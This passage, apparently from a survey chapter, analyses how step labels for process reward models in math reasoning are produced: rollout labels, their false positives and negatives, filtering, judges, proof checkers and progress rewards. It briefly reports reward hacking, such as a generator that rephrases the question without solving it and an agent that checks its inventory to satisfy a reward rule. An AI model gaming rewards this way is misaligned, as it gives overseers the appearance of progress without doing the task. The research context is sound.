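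A *false positive* is a positive label on a wrong step, and a *false negative* is a negative label on a right step, which occurs when the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. For example, a solution to an olympiad problem might begin by restating the question correctly. If the completer solves this problem on only 5% of its attempts, it will probably succeed about as often after the restatement, so eight rollouts may well all fail.

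A hard label is positive if at least one of the $N$ rollouts from a step succeeds. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the label is positive with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a wrong step, this is the chance of a false positive, and $p$ is the rate at which the completer recovers from the error. With eight rollouts and a 10% recovery rate, a wrong step gets a positive label with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. For a right step, the chance of a false negative is $(1-p)^N$. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a right step, eight rollouts give it a negative label with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%.

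The formula includes $p$ but no measure of whether the step is valid. In this example, the wrong step is more likely to get a positive label (57%) than the right one (34%), because the completer reaches the right answer more often from it. Soft labels have the same problem, since with enough rollouts they would approach 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the right one.

### Changing the number of rollouts or the completer

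More rollouts reduce one error and increase the other:

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step with 10% recovery gets a positive label | Right step with 5% success gets a negative label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

The expression $1-(1-p)^N$ is also the success rate of a solver that succeeds if any of its $N$ attempts is right. An eight-rollout hard label therefore measures what a much stronger solver than the completer could do from that step. This may be why hard labels in the *Math-Shepherd* check agreed less with people as rollouts increased. The problems were easy and the completer was large, so false positives were probably the main risk.

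Replacing the completer with a stronger one has a similar effect because it raises $p$. Suppose a better completer succeeds 30% of the time from both steps in the table. With eight rollouts, the chance of a false negative falls from 66% to 6%, but the chance of a false positive rises from 57% to 94%. A stronger completer would help if it improved more at finishing correct work than at repairing incorrect work, but those two abilities tend to improve together.

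Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SCAN* that the completer's strength should match the difficulty of the problem. A strong model may reach the right answer to an easy problem even from a faulty start, and a weak model may fail on an olympiad problem from any start. In both cases, good and bad steps get the same labels.

Another option is to require more than one success for a positive label. Requiring at least two out of eight lowers the false-positive rate in the example from 57% to 19%, but raises the false-negative rate from 66% to 94%. As Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training examples, the resulting PRMs got worse at both best-of-N and ProcessBench. They recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. In their data, rejecting more right steps seems to have done more damage than accepting more wrong ones.

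### Sampling error

Both errors above arise because value differs from correctness. Rollout labels can also be wrong about value, because they estimate it from a small sample. If $p$ is 0.1, a hard label from eight rollouts comes out positive 57% of the time, so two runs on the same step would disagree about half the time. A soft label also varies, with variance $p(1-p)/N$. For $p=0.5$ and eight rollouts, its standard deviation is about 0.18.

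*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* argues that the usual training loss makes this worse by treating the observed fraction as the true probability. A PRM may then fit sampling noise. The paper proposes treating the label as a count, such as three successes out of eight, which preserves the sample size.

Sampling error shrinks slowly with more rollouts, since halving the standard deviation takes four times as many. This error matters even if the goal is to measure only a step's value and not its validity. But the disagreement over the face-mask solution would remain no matter how many rollouts were run.

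### How often rollout labels disagree with people

Ding and colleagues measured the errors on ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step. They used two Llama models and two Qwen mathematics models, all open, as completers, with eight rollouts per step. They took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error. Of the labelled solutions, 56.2% were noisy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

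These figures are high partly because one bad label can move the predicted error to a different step, which makes the whole solution count as mislabeled, and partly because most of the solutions in ProcessBench are to olympiad-level problems. Labels on easier training problems should be more accurate.

For each problem, Ding and colleagues also had the completer make 16 attempts from scratch and recorded how many succeeded. When the rollouts placed the error too early, the problem was usually one the completer seldom solved, as one would expect of false negatives. With the Qwen model, the rollouts placed the error too late mostly on problems the model usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing errors. With the Llama model, these mistakes were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. Correct labels were most common on problems the completer usually solved. When the rollouts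 on those problems found an error but misplaced it, they tended to put it slightly too late, often by only a step or so.

Accumulating mistakes could explain why automatic labels mark the first error too late. The completer, the model that finishes the solution from each step, can repair the first mistake, so the faulty step gets a positive label. After two or three more steps that build on the mistake, the completer can no longer recover, and the step at that point gets the first negative label.

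Xie and colleagues compared single steps instead of whole solutions. They used seven Qwen models to produce hard labels for a test subset of PRM800K, and these labels agreed with the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5%, and a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. A larger completer therefore did not always produce better labels, which is expected given the trade-off between the two errors.

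Labelers marked 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct. If the test subset has a similar mix, labeling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than any of the seven completers did. But some of the disagreements aren't completer errors, because PRM800K's rules required labelers to reject some true steps.

### Self-correction

Models that check and revise their own work make false positives more likely. In the prime-factor example, a rollout might correct the earlier claim that 481 is prime and go on to answer 40. The correction is good evidence that the earlier step was wrong, but the ordinary procedure counts the rollout as evidence that the step was right.

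Xie and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a language model read the successful rollouts and discount those that explicitly corrected the step being labeled. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the reader, agreement with the human labels rose for all seven completers, by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 61.0% to 68.2%.

Self-correction is therefore a source of error, but it explains only part of the disagreement, since about a third of the labels still differed from the human ones. The check cannot help with correct steps from which the completer fails to finish the solution, and it would miss the face-mask solution, where no rollout needs to correct "2 days in a day".

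### Positive labels that rest on one success

A hard label treats a step with one success in 16 rollouts the same as a step with 16 successes. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how positive labels based on so few successes affect a PRM. It uses an existing collection of about 565,000 solutions to problems that include images, with 16 rollouts per step.

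Their analysis treats a step as unreliable if its true success rate is below some threshold. The true rate is unknown, but the number of successes is evidence about it. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and the threshold is 25%, the probability that the true rate is below the threshold is about 95% after one success in 16 attempts, 43% after four, and 1% after eight. The figures depend on these assumptions, but under the team's model the probability always falls as successes increase.

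They then trained PRMs on different quarters of the collection and tested them on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human step labels:

| Quarter of the data | Steps with a negative label | Average success rate per step | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 | 63.4 |
| Lowest average success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 64.2 |
| As many solutions as possible with both positive and negative labels | 11.0% | 0.72 | 64.7 |

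Both selected sets beat the random one, probably because they contain about three times as many negative steps. The sets in the last two rows have similar shares of negative steps, but the one with higher success rates did half a point better. The team attributes this to that set's more reliable positive labels, but this is weak evidence on its own because the difference is small and the two sets also contain different mixtures of solutions.

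Li and colleagues also tried relabelling weak positives as negatives. When they required at least three successes out of 16 for a positive label, F1 on the full collection fell from 65.1 to 63.0 with one base model and from 65.6 to 62.7 with the other. They think the stricter rule labelled correct steps on hard problems as negative. In their analysis, "unreliable" means that the success rate is low, which can result from either a wrong step or a hard problem, so the count alone is not enough to identify a wrong step.

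### Rewarding progress

So far, this section has treated correctness as the standard and value as an imperfect measure of it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) dispute that standard. They want step rewards that help a generator find right answers, either during a search or through reinforcement learning. A generator may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. A PRM that penalizes all such steps could make it less likely to try approaches that would eventually work.

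They do not recommend using value directly either. One of their examples involves beam search, which builds several partial solutions at once, scores the possible next steps, and keeps only the most promising results. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. If the first starts from a partial solution with a value of 0.60 and the second from one with a value of 0.30, the values afterwards are 0.55 and 0.50. A search that ranks by value then prefers the step that made things worse, because value mostly reflects how good the partial solution already was.

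Setlur and colleagues therefore reward the change in value, which they call progress:

$$A_t^{\mu} = V^{\mu}(s_{\le t}) - V^{\mu}(s_{<t}).$$

Here $V^{\mu}(s_{\le t})$ is the value of the solution through step $t$, and $V^{\mu}(s_{<t})$ is its value just before that step. Both values are relative to a model $\mu$, called the *prover*, which serves as the completer. In reinforcement learning, they add this progress, multiplied by a constant, to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

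The prover should differ from the generator. Standard reinforcement learning already accounts for how each step changes the generator's own chance of success, so measuring progress with the generator adds nothing. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so progress measured with either is close to zero at most steps.

The formula for hard labels reappears here. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the generator $K$ attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a perfect checker picks the best attempt, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Take two possible steps, one with $p=0.1$ and the other with $p=0.4$:

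| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts separate the steps better than one, but with 32 the difference between the steps almost disappears. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues got the best results with four attempts and worse results with two or 32. The best prover was sometimes weaker than the generator. A 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter generator more than the generator did when used as its own prover.

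They also used value from a strong prover as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the generator learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so each rephrasing has a high value. Rewarding progress instead, meaning the change in value, removes this incentive because rephrasing doesn't change the value. Correctness labels alone would not remove it, since a restatement of the question is true. PRM800K's labelers could mark such a step as neutral, but many PRMs count neutral steps as good.

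With progress as an additional signal, beam search on MATH was more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an ORM, and used 1.5 to 5 times less compute. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was over 6% higher than with outcome rewards, and the generator needed five to six times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained generator also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

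Setlur and colleagues measured these large gains by final answers, which cannot show whether the generator's reasoning became more or less sound. They compared progress with outcome rewards and with PRMs that predict plain value, so the results do not show that progress beats human judgments of correctness. Rewarding progress would not penalize the error in the face-mask solution either. With the soft labels assumed earlier, the step containing "2 days in a day" raises the value from 0.875 to 1, so it earns a reward of 0.125.

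*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act over many steps. Going back to run rollouts from each action is impractical because some actions cannot be reversed. The paper instead estimates progress by dividing the probability a model assigns to an action after reinforcement learning by the probability it assigned before, much as Yuan and colleagues do with reasoning steps.

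### When value is the right thing to measure

Setlur and colleagues' argument is strongest when a program can check the final answer and nobody needs the working. A step then matters for its effect on the chance of success. A search has to decide which partial solution gets more computing, and a valid step on a hopeless route is a poor choice. In training, a wrong idea that often leads the generator to a right one may be worth encouraging.

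A PRM trained to find mistakes may not help much with such decisions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to judge whether steps are correct. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, using the PRM to choose among eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Using it to guide a search step by step gave at most 71.9%, although the search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight complete solutions was right on 79.8% of the problems, so the PRM sometimes failed to pick a right answer that the generator had produced.

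Cinquin and colleagues blame poor estimates of value at early steps. The correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable even with a perfect estimate of value, because the final answer also depends on which mistakes the generator happens to make later. The experiment shows that the one PRM it tested guides search poorly. It doesn't show that a PRM trained to predict value would do better, because it didn't run the same searches with one.

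Value is a poor substitute for correctness when someone will read or rely on the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues mention teaching, where a student needs to see correct steps, and answering questions from sources, where a reader cannot trust an answer without knowing what supports it. They also give a safety reason for paying special attention to bad reasoning behind right answers. When answers are easy to check, a system can filter out the wrong ones, so the remaining errors are in solutions that reach the right answer, like the face-mask example.

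Sound reasoning may help even when only the answer matters. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline to answer the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut the rate of wrong answers about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for a generator trained on human-written solutions, but only about threefold for one trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. They tentatively suggest that a reward model can better estimate how reliable an answer is when the steps behind it are usually sound.

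The clearest failure is in finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs, trained from the same base model, on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in about 174 of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found it in about 19. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the two training sets also contained different solutions. But rollout labels are most likely to mark a bad step as correct in solutions like these, and a PRM trained on them would be expected to do the same.

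## Filtered rollout labels and labels from model judges

Rollout labels can be wrong because the completer corrects a faulty step or fails to reach the right answer from a sound one. Some researchers argue that automatic labels can become good enough without more human annotation, because a program can look for signs of these failures and drop or correct the affected labels. Others take labels from a language model or a proof checker instead of using rollouts. Every method still relies on some source it assumes is correct, and a PRM trained on the labels can learn that source's mistakes.

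### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues combine rollouts with a *judge*, a language model that they prompt to check a solution. Their procedure, consensus filtering, looks for the first error in each solution twice:

1. A completer writes eight rollouts from each step. The first step from which all eight fail counts as the first error.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, reads the problem and the solution without seeing the known answer. It writes an analysis of each paragraph in turn and stops at the first error it finds.
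3. If both methods name the same step, or neither finds an error, the solution stays in the training set. Otherwise the team discards it.

The filter kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the filtered set did much better than one trained on the rollout labels for all 860,000, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all of them. On best-of-8, the three barely differed. Every surviving label is one that the judge also gave, so the rollouts only select a subset of the judge's labels. Using the smaller set shortens training but doesn't reduce labelling effort, because the team still had to run both methods on every solution.

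Agreement between the two methods is good evidence that a label is right if they make different mistakes. Suppose each method gives the right verdict on 60% of flawed ten-step solutions, its wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the other nine steps and "no error", and the two methods' mistakes are independent. Then both methods are right on 36% of the solutions and agree on a wrong verdict on only 1.6%, so about 96% of the labels kept are right. But if every wrong verdict is "no error", the methods agree on a wrong verdict on 16% of the solutions, and only about 69% of the labels kept are right.

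When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, its steps tend to be labeled correct based on rollouts, so the final label depends on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 90.9% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, but it found the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. The solutions and rollouts also came from Qwen models, which may accept some of the same bad arguments.

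Even so, the filter seems to remove many bad labels. The team's PRMs trained on filtered data had an average F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Both did better than the judge that had checked the data, which scored 61.2 despite being much larger than the smaller PRM. The 7-billion-parameter PRM also found the error in about 290 of the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step, compared with about 174 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Some of that lead may come from the amount of data, since Ding and colleagues list 1.5 million training samples for the filtered PRM and 264,000 for the PRM800K one.

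*SPRM* (2026) applies a similar rule to single steps. It uses a step's credit label only when two automatic signals agree on whether the step helped.

### Why hard labels do better after filtering

In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million training examples down to 1.5 million and trained PRMs on hard and soft labels from each set. Before filtering, the two kinds of label did about equally well. Filtering improved both, but hard labels then did much better than soft labels on best-of-8 and ProcessBench.

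In unfiltered data, hard and soft labels have different errors. For example, a sound step in a difficult problem and a mistake that the completer sometimes repairs might each lead to success in two of eight rollouts. Both steps would then get a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25. The hard label is correct for the sound step but wrong for the mistake. The soft label is too low for the sound step, but it is closer to correct for the mistake than the hard label is.

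Filtering removes many of the repaired mistakes, because the judge places the error at the mistaken step and the rollouts place it later or find none. Most of the remaining steps with at least one success are sound, so they should be labeled 1 rather than 0.25. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that whether a step is correct does not depend on what happens later, so a fractional label on a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to separate good steps from bad ones. They add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the fraction, and that noise probably hid the difference before filtering.

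### Correcting for the completer's ability

Ding and colleagues try to clean up rollout labels without a model judge. Their method, SCAN, first measures self-confidence, their term for the share of the completer's attempts at a problem that reach the known answer.

For their first dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct served as both generator and completer. It wrote 64 or 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and the share with right answers gave its self-confidence on that problem. The team then kept only problems with high self-confidence and treated the solutions in two ways:

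- If a solution had the right answer, every step counted as correct, and the team ran no rollouts.
- If it had a wrong answer, the completer wrote eight rollouts from each step in order, until it reached a step from which all eight failed.

That last step gets a label of 0. Rollouts tend to place errors slightly late, so the real mistake may be just before it. SCAN therefore gives the two preceding steps a corrected soft label,

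$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\,1\right),$$

where $c_t$ is the share of rollouts from step $t$ that succeed and $SC$ is the self-confidence. Earlier steps get a label of 1.

Suppose self-confidence is 0.8 and step 7 is the first from which every rollout fails. Steps 1 to 4 get a label of 1. If seven of eight rollouts succeed after step 5, the ratio is 0.875/0.8, which is above 1, so step 5 also gets 1. If four of eight succeed after step 6, its label is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63. Dividing by self-confidence compensates for a weak completer, which would otherwise make sound steps look bad. Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio but turn it into a yes-or-no label.

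With 101,000 samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the resulting PRM had an average F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench. A set of 197,000, which added samples from two other small models, raised it to 59.1. A PRM trained on PRM800K from the same base model scored 56.5. The averages are close, but the two kinds of PRM make different errors:

| ProcessBench subset | Flawed solutions, PRM800K | Flawed solutions, SCAN (197,000) | Flawless solutions, PRM800K | Flawless solutions, SCAN (197,000) |
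|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 72.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 58.6% | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 44.2% | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 37.8% | 86.3% | 53.1% |

The SCAN PRM finds more errors in every subset, but it also rejects about half of the olympiad-level solutions that contain no errors. A PRM would behave like this if it had learned to predict value, the chance of success from a given step, because that chance can be low on a hard problem even after a sound step.

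The paper also reports a gain of 39.2 points, but that is over the base model prompted as a judge, which scored 19.9. The share of mislabelled solutions on ProcessBench is a more direct measure. SCAN cut that share from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Part of the reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the completer seldom solves.

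SCAN still relies on the known answer, so any flawed solution that reaches it enters the training set with every step marked correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts cannot fix this. In a small sample, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Reference answers can also be wrong. The PRM got worse when the team added synthetic problems, and they suspect that many of these were unsolvable or had incorrect reference answers.

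SCAN's labels can also be combined with a judge's. With 100,000 samples and QwQ-32B as the judge, consensus filtering gave an F1 of 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with SCAN's.

### Discounting repairs and relabelling

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie and colleagues give their judge the narrower task of finding successful rollouts that explicitly correct the step being labelled. Those rollouts then count as failures for that step.

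This removes some false positives but does nothing for sound steps that the completer failed to finish. A judge cannot easily identify these, because a later failure is not evidence about the earlier step. Xie and colleagues therefore let the PRM revise its own training labels:

1. They train a PRM on the labels that the judge has corrected.
2. The PRM scores every step in its training set.
3. If a score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label.
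4. They train the PRM again and repeat the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

Suppose a sound step has a label of 0 because all eight rollouts failed. If the PRM was trained on many similar steps with positive labels, it may give this one a score of 0.8, which then becomes the new label. A step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.85 keeps its label in the first round.

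The team used 128,000 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model for each role. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling. The reported gain of up to 27 points is the difference between the first and last scores. The first score was low compared with the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues' PRM reached with unfiltered rollout labels on 860,000 solutions. On best-of-8, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

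In the prime-factor example, the PRM's score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 after the judge's corrections, and to 35.8 after relabelling.

Relabelling works only if the PRM is usually right when its score clearly contradicts a label. Xie and colleagues argue that it is, because little noise remains after the judge's corrections. However, in their check against PRM800K, about 31% of the corrected labels from this completer still differed from the human ones, although PRM800K's rules explain some of the mismatches. The higher F1 suggests that relabelling fixes more labels than it spoils, but it can fix only those that the PRM's scores clearly contradict. If rollouts consistently mark some kind of bad step as correct, the PRM learns to do the same, so its scores match the labels and the error remains.

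### Judge labels and written checks

A judge can also label steps without any rollouts. Zhang and colleagues did this for comparison, using the same model and prompt as in their filter. Judge labels are at least meant to measure whether a step is valid, so a judge can reject "there are 2 days in a day" even though the solution goes on to reach the right number of masks.

Labels from a model judge rely on the judge's assessment instead of a known answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that such labels merely distil the abilities of a stronger model into the PRM. That may be enough for someone who wants a small, fast checker. But if the judge and the generator both misclassify 481 as prime, the judge will approve the step, and there is no known answer to reveal the mistake.

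A reward model can also write an analysis of a step before judging it. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses of each PRM800K case, each ending in "yes" or "no". They kept the analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 289,000 of them. In a second stage, they trained the model on pairs of analyses to prefer the one with the right verdict. At test time, the model writes ten analyses of each step, and the step's score is the average probability of "yes".

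Average F1 on ProcessBench was 65.2 after the first stage and 70.4 after the second. Training the same base model directly on PRM800K's labels gave 56.5, and the Llama model that wrote the analyses scored 58.0 as a judge. Written checks therefore led to a higher F1 with the same human labels, although ten analyses per step take much more computing than a single score.

This method still relies on existing human labels for the ground truth, but it reduces the need for new ones. The filter checks only the verdict, so an analysis that rejects a bad step for a mistaken reason stays in the training set, just as a flawed solution with the right answer gets a positive outcome label. Lucky guesses are common because there are only two possible verdicts.

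### Labels from proof checkers

If a solution is in a formal language, a program can check each step by calculation. Kamoi and colleagues use this to label steps in a method called FoVer. In one of their examples, the premises are A → B (if A is true, so is B), B → C and A, and the task is to decide whether C follows. A model writes:

1. A → B and A are true, so B is true.
2. B and A → B are true, so C is true.

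C follows from the premises, but step 2 is invalid because it uses A → B where it needs B → C. To check a step, FoVer uses the solver Z3 to test whether the statements the step relies on can all be true together with the negation of its conclusion. If they cannot, the step is valid. In step 2, B and A → B can both be true while C is false, so the step gets a negative label, although a label based on the final answer would be positive.

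The team used Z3 to label 20,000 steps like these. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to label another 20,000 steps, taken from formal proofs about the answers to grade-school word problems. Half of the 40,000 steps are wrong. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had already labelled steps in a similar way, by where the compiler for the proof language Lean 4 reports the first error.

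Most solutions that a PRM has to judge are in ordinary language, so Kamoi and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to them. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. After training, AUROC on ProcessBench rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not comparable with F1. When the PRMs picked one of seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics sets rose by only 1.7 points with the Llama model and 1.4 with the Qwen model.

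The rules of logic now provide the ground truth, and a checker's verdicts do not depend on the generator's misconceptions. But the checker tests only the formal text, so if that text misstates the word problem, a valid proof can establish the wrong result. The PRM can also make mistakes on ordinary text that no checker has examined. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the related argument that a generator can still learn to game any PRM, because a PRM is a learned verifier. The paper proposes checking steps with a program during training instead.

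### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues train PRMs without human labels, known answers or a stronger judge. They take the solutions in PRM800K, without the labels, and use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to estimate where the first error is in each. To test whether a step is the first error, they put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after that step, then read the probabilities the model assigns to these signs.

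Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. An error in step 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22 for no error. Step 3 is the most plausible position for the error. The method uses the logarithm of this product as the score.

A judge could work this way on one solution at a time, but Gadetsky and colleagues join many marked solutions into one long text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same model, to choose error positions with a high joint score. The trained PRM reads each solution separately.

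On all four ProcessBench subsets, it scored higher than the same model acting as a judge. F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. These scores are still well below those of the best PRMs trained with filtered or human labels. On best-of-8, it averaged 60.1% over three problem sets, while nine supervised PRMs ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, so the test hardly separated them.

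In reinforcement learning, two Qwen mathematics models completed training against the unsupervised PRM with no sign of reward hacking, but their training collapsed against a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. The smaller model averaged about four points higher with the unsupervised PRM than with rewards for correct final answers. However, a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit both PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why the unsupervised PRM was more robust.

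This method treats the scoring model's existing judgments as correct. Joint scoring favours labels that are consistent with one another, but consistent labels can still be wrong. The score could become very high when every solution got the same label, wherever the errors were, so the team had to add a correction. Mistakes that the scoring model shares with the generator are harder to fix, because the procedure never checks the labels against anything outside the model.

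### Asking whether each step made progress

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present DM-PRM, a method that uses Jev 1.13 instead of training a reward model. Jev is a closed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They tested the method on agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each attempt, Jev receives a log of the agent's actions and one question per step, asking whether that step made progress toward completing the task.

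The answers become rewards for training the agent. If $p$ is the probability of "yes" for a step, its reward is

$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers for all steps in eight attempts at the same task. The method multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the usual signal from the outcome. Steps can therefore earn different rewards even when every attempt fails, as happened on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks in the first round of training.

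The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Adding DM-PRM raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld rooms seen during training, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop.

To find out whether any step reward would help, Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule. An action got 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier one with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 rounds, the agent succeeded on 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks with the rule, 37.1% with outcomes alone and 72.1% with Jev. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

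On WebShop, Jev's answers gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46, because an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product. With these rewards, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another.

The scores this method treats as the truth reflect more than Jev's opinion. Jev can see from the log whether the attempt succeeded, although in ALFWorld the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did. The question Jev answers also defines what counts as progress. For WebShop, the team chose the wording by testing four versions on scripted attempts whose steps had known labels, so the method's design relied on labelled steps even though its training doesn't use any.

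DM-PRM's developers do not know what data Jev learned from, so they cannot easily predict which mistakes it shares with the agent. Jev's answers also measure progress rather than validity, and a step can move a task forward for a bad reason. The answers are therefore closer to what Setlur and colleagues want to reward than to PRM800K labels.

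## Which labels train the better reward model

Rollout labels differ from human labels on many steps, so PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels should differ too. Published comparisons disagree on which PRM is better. The result depends mostly on whether a test counts correct answers or checks whether the PRM finds the errors, and few of the comparisons change only the labels.

### Math-Shepherd's labels against PRM800K

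In 2023 the *Math-Shepherd* team trained one PRM on their own rollout labels and another on the human labels in PRM800K. They used each PRM separately to choose among up to 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, and the one trained on rollout labels gave higher accuracy.

The team offered two explanations for this result other than the labels themselves: their training set was four times larger than PRM800K, and it came from open models like the one they were testing. For PRM800K, OpenAI's labelers read solutions from a generator built on GPT-4. A PRM trained on those solutions learns what mistakes look like in GPT-4's writing, and a much weaker open model may make different mistakes or lay out its work differently.

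The team add in the paper's limitations section that this mismatch may have made PRM800K unsuitable for their generators. They therefore call the effect of noise in their own labels "still undetermined" and leave a full comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

The result is still useful in practice, because someone with an open generator in 2023 did better by using rollouts to label solutions from similar models than by reusing PRM800K. But it doesn't show how rollout labels would have compared with human labels on the same solutions. The test also measured only final-answer correctness, which rollout labels are built to predict.

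### Four sets of labels and one base model

Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team at Alibaba, ran a broader comparison in 2025. They trained four PRMs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets of labels:

- the rollout labels that the *Math-Shepherd* team had published;
- new rollout labels, for which Qwen2.5-Math models completed solutions written by Qwen2-Math models, with eight rollouts per step;
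- judge labels on the same solutions as the new rollout labels, from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct;
- the human labels in PRM800K, without the samples that overlapped with the test set.

They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8. For best-of-8, they scored each answer by multiplying the PRM's scores for its steps, and they averaged the accuracy over seven sets of problems.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
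|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| New rollout labels | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge labels | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No PRM (majority voting) | – | 66.2% | – |

Training on the new rollout labels gave a score 1.0 point higher than training on human labels on best-of-8, but 16.4 points lower on ProcessBench. Judge labels ranked between the two on both tests. The older *Math-Shepherd* labels, which also come from rollouts, ranked last on both, so not every set of rollout labels outperforms human labels on best-of-8.

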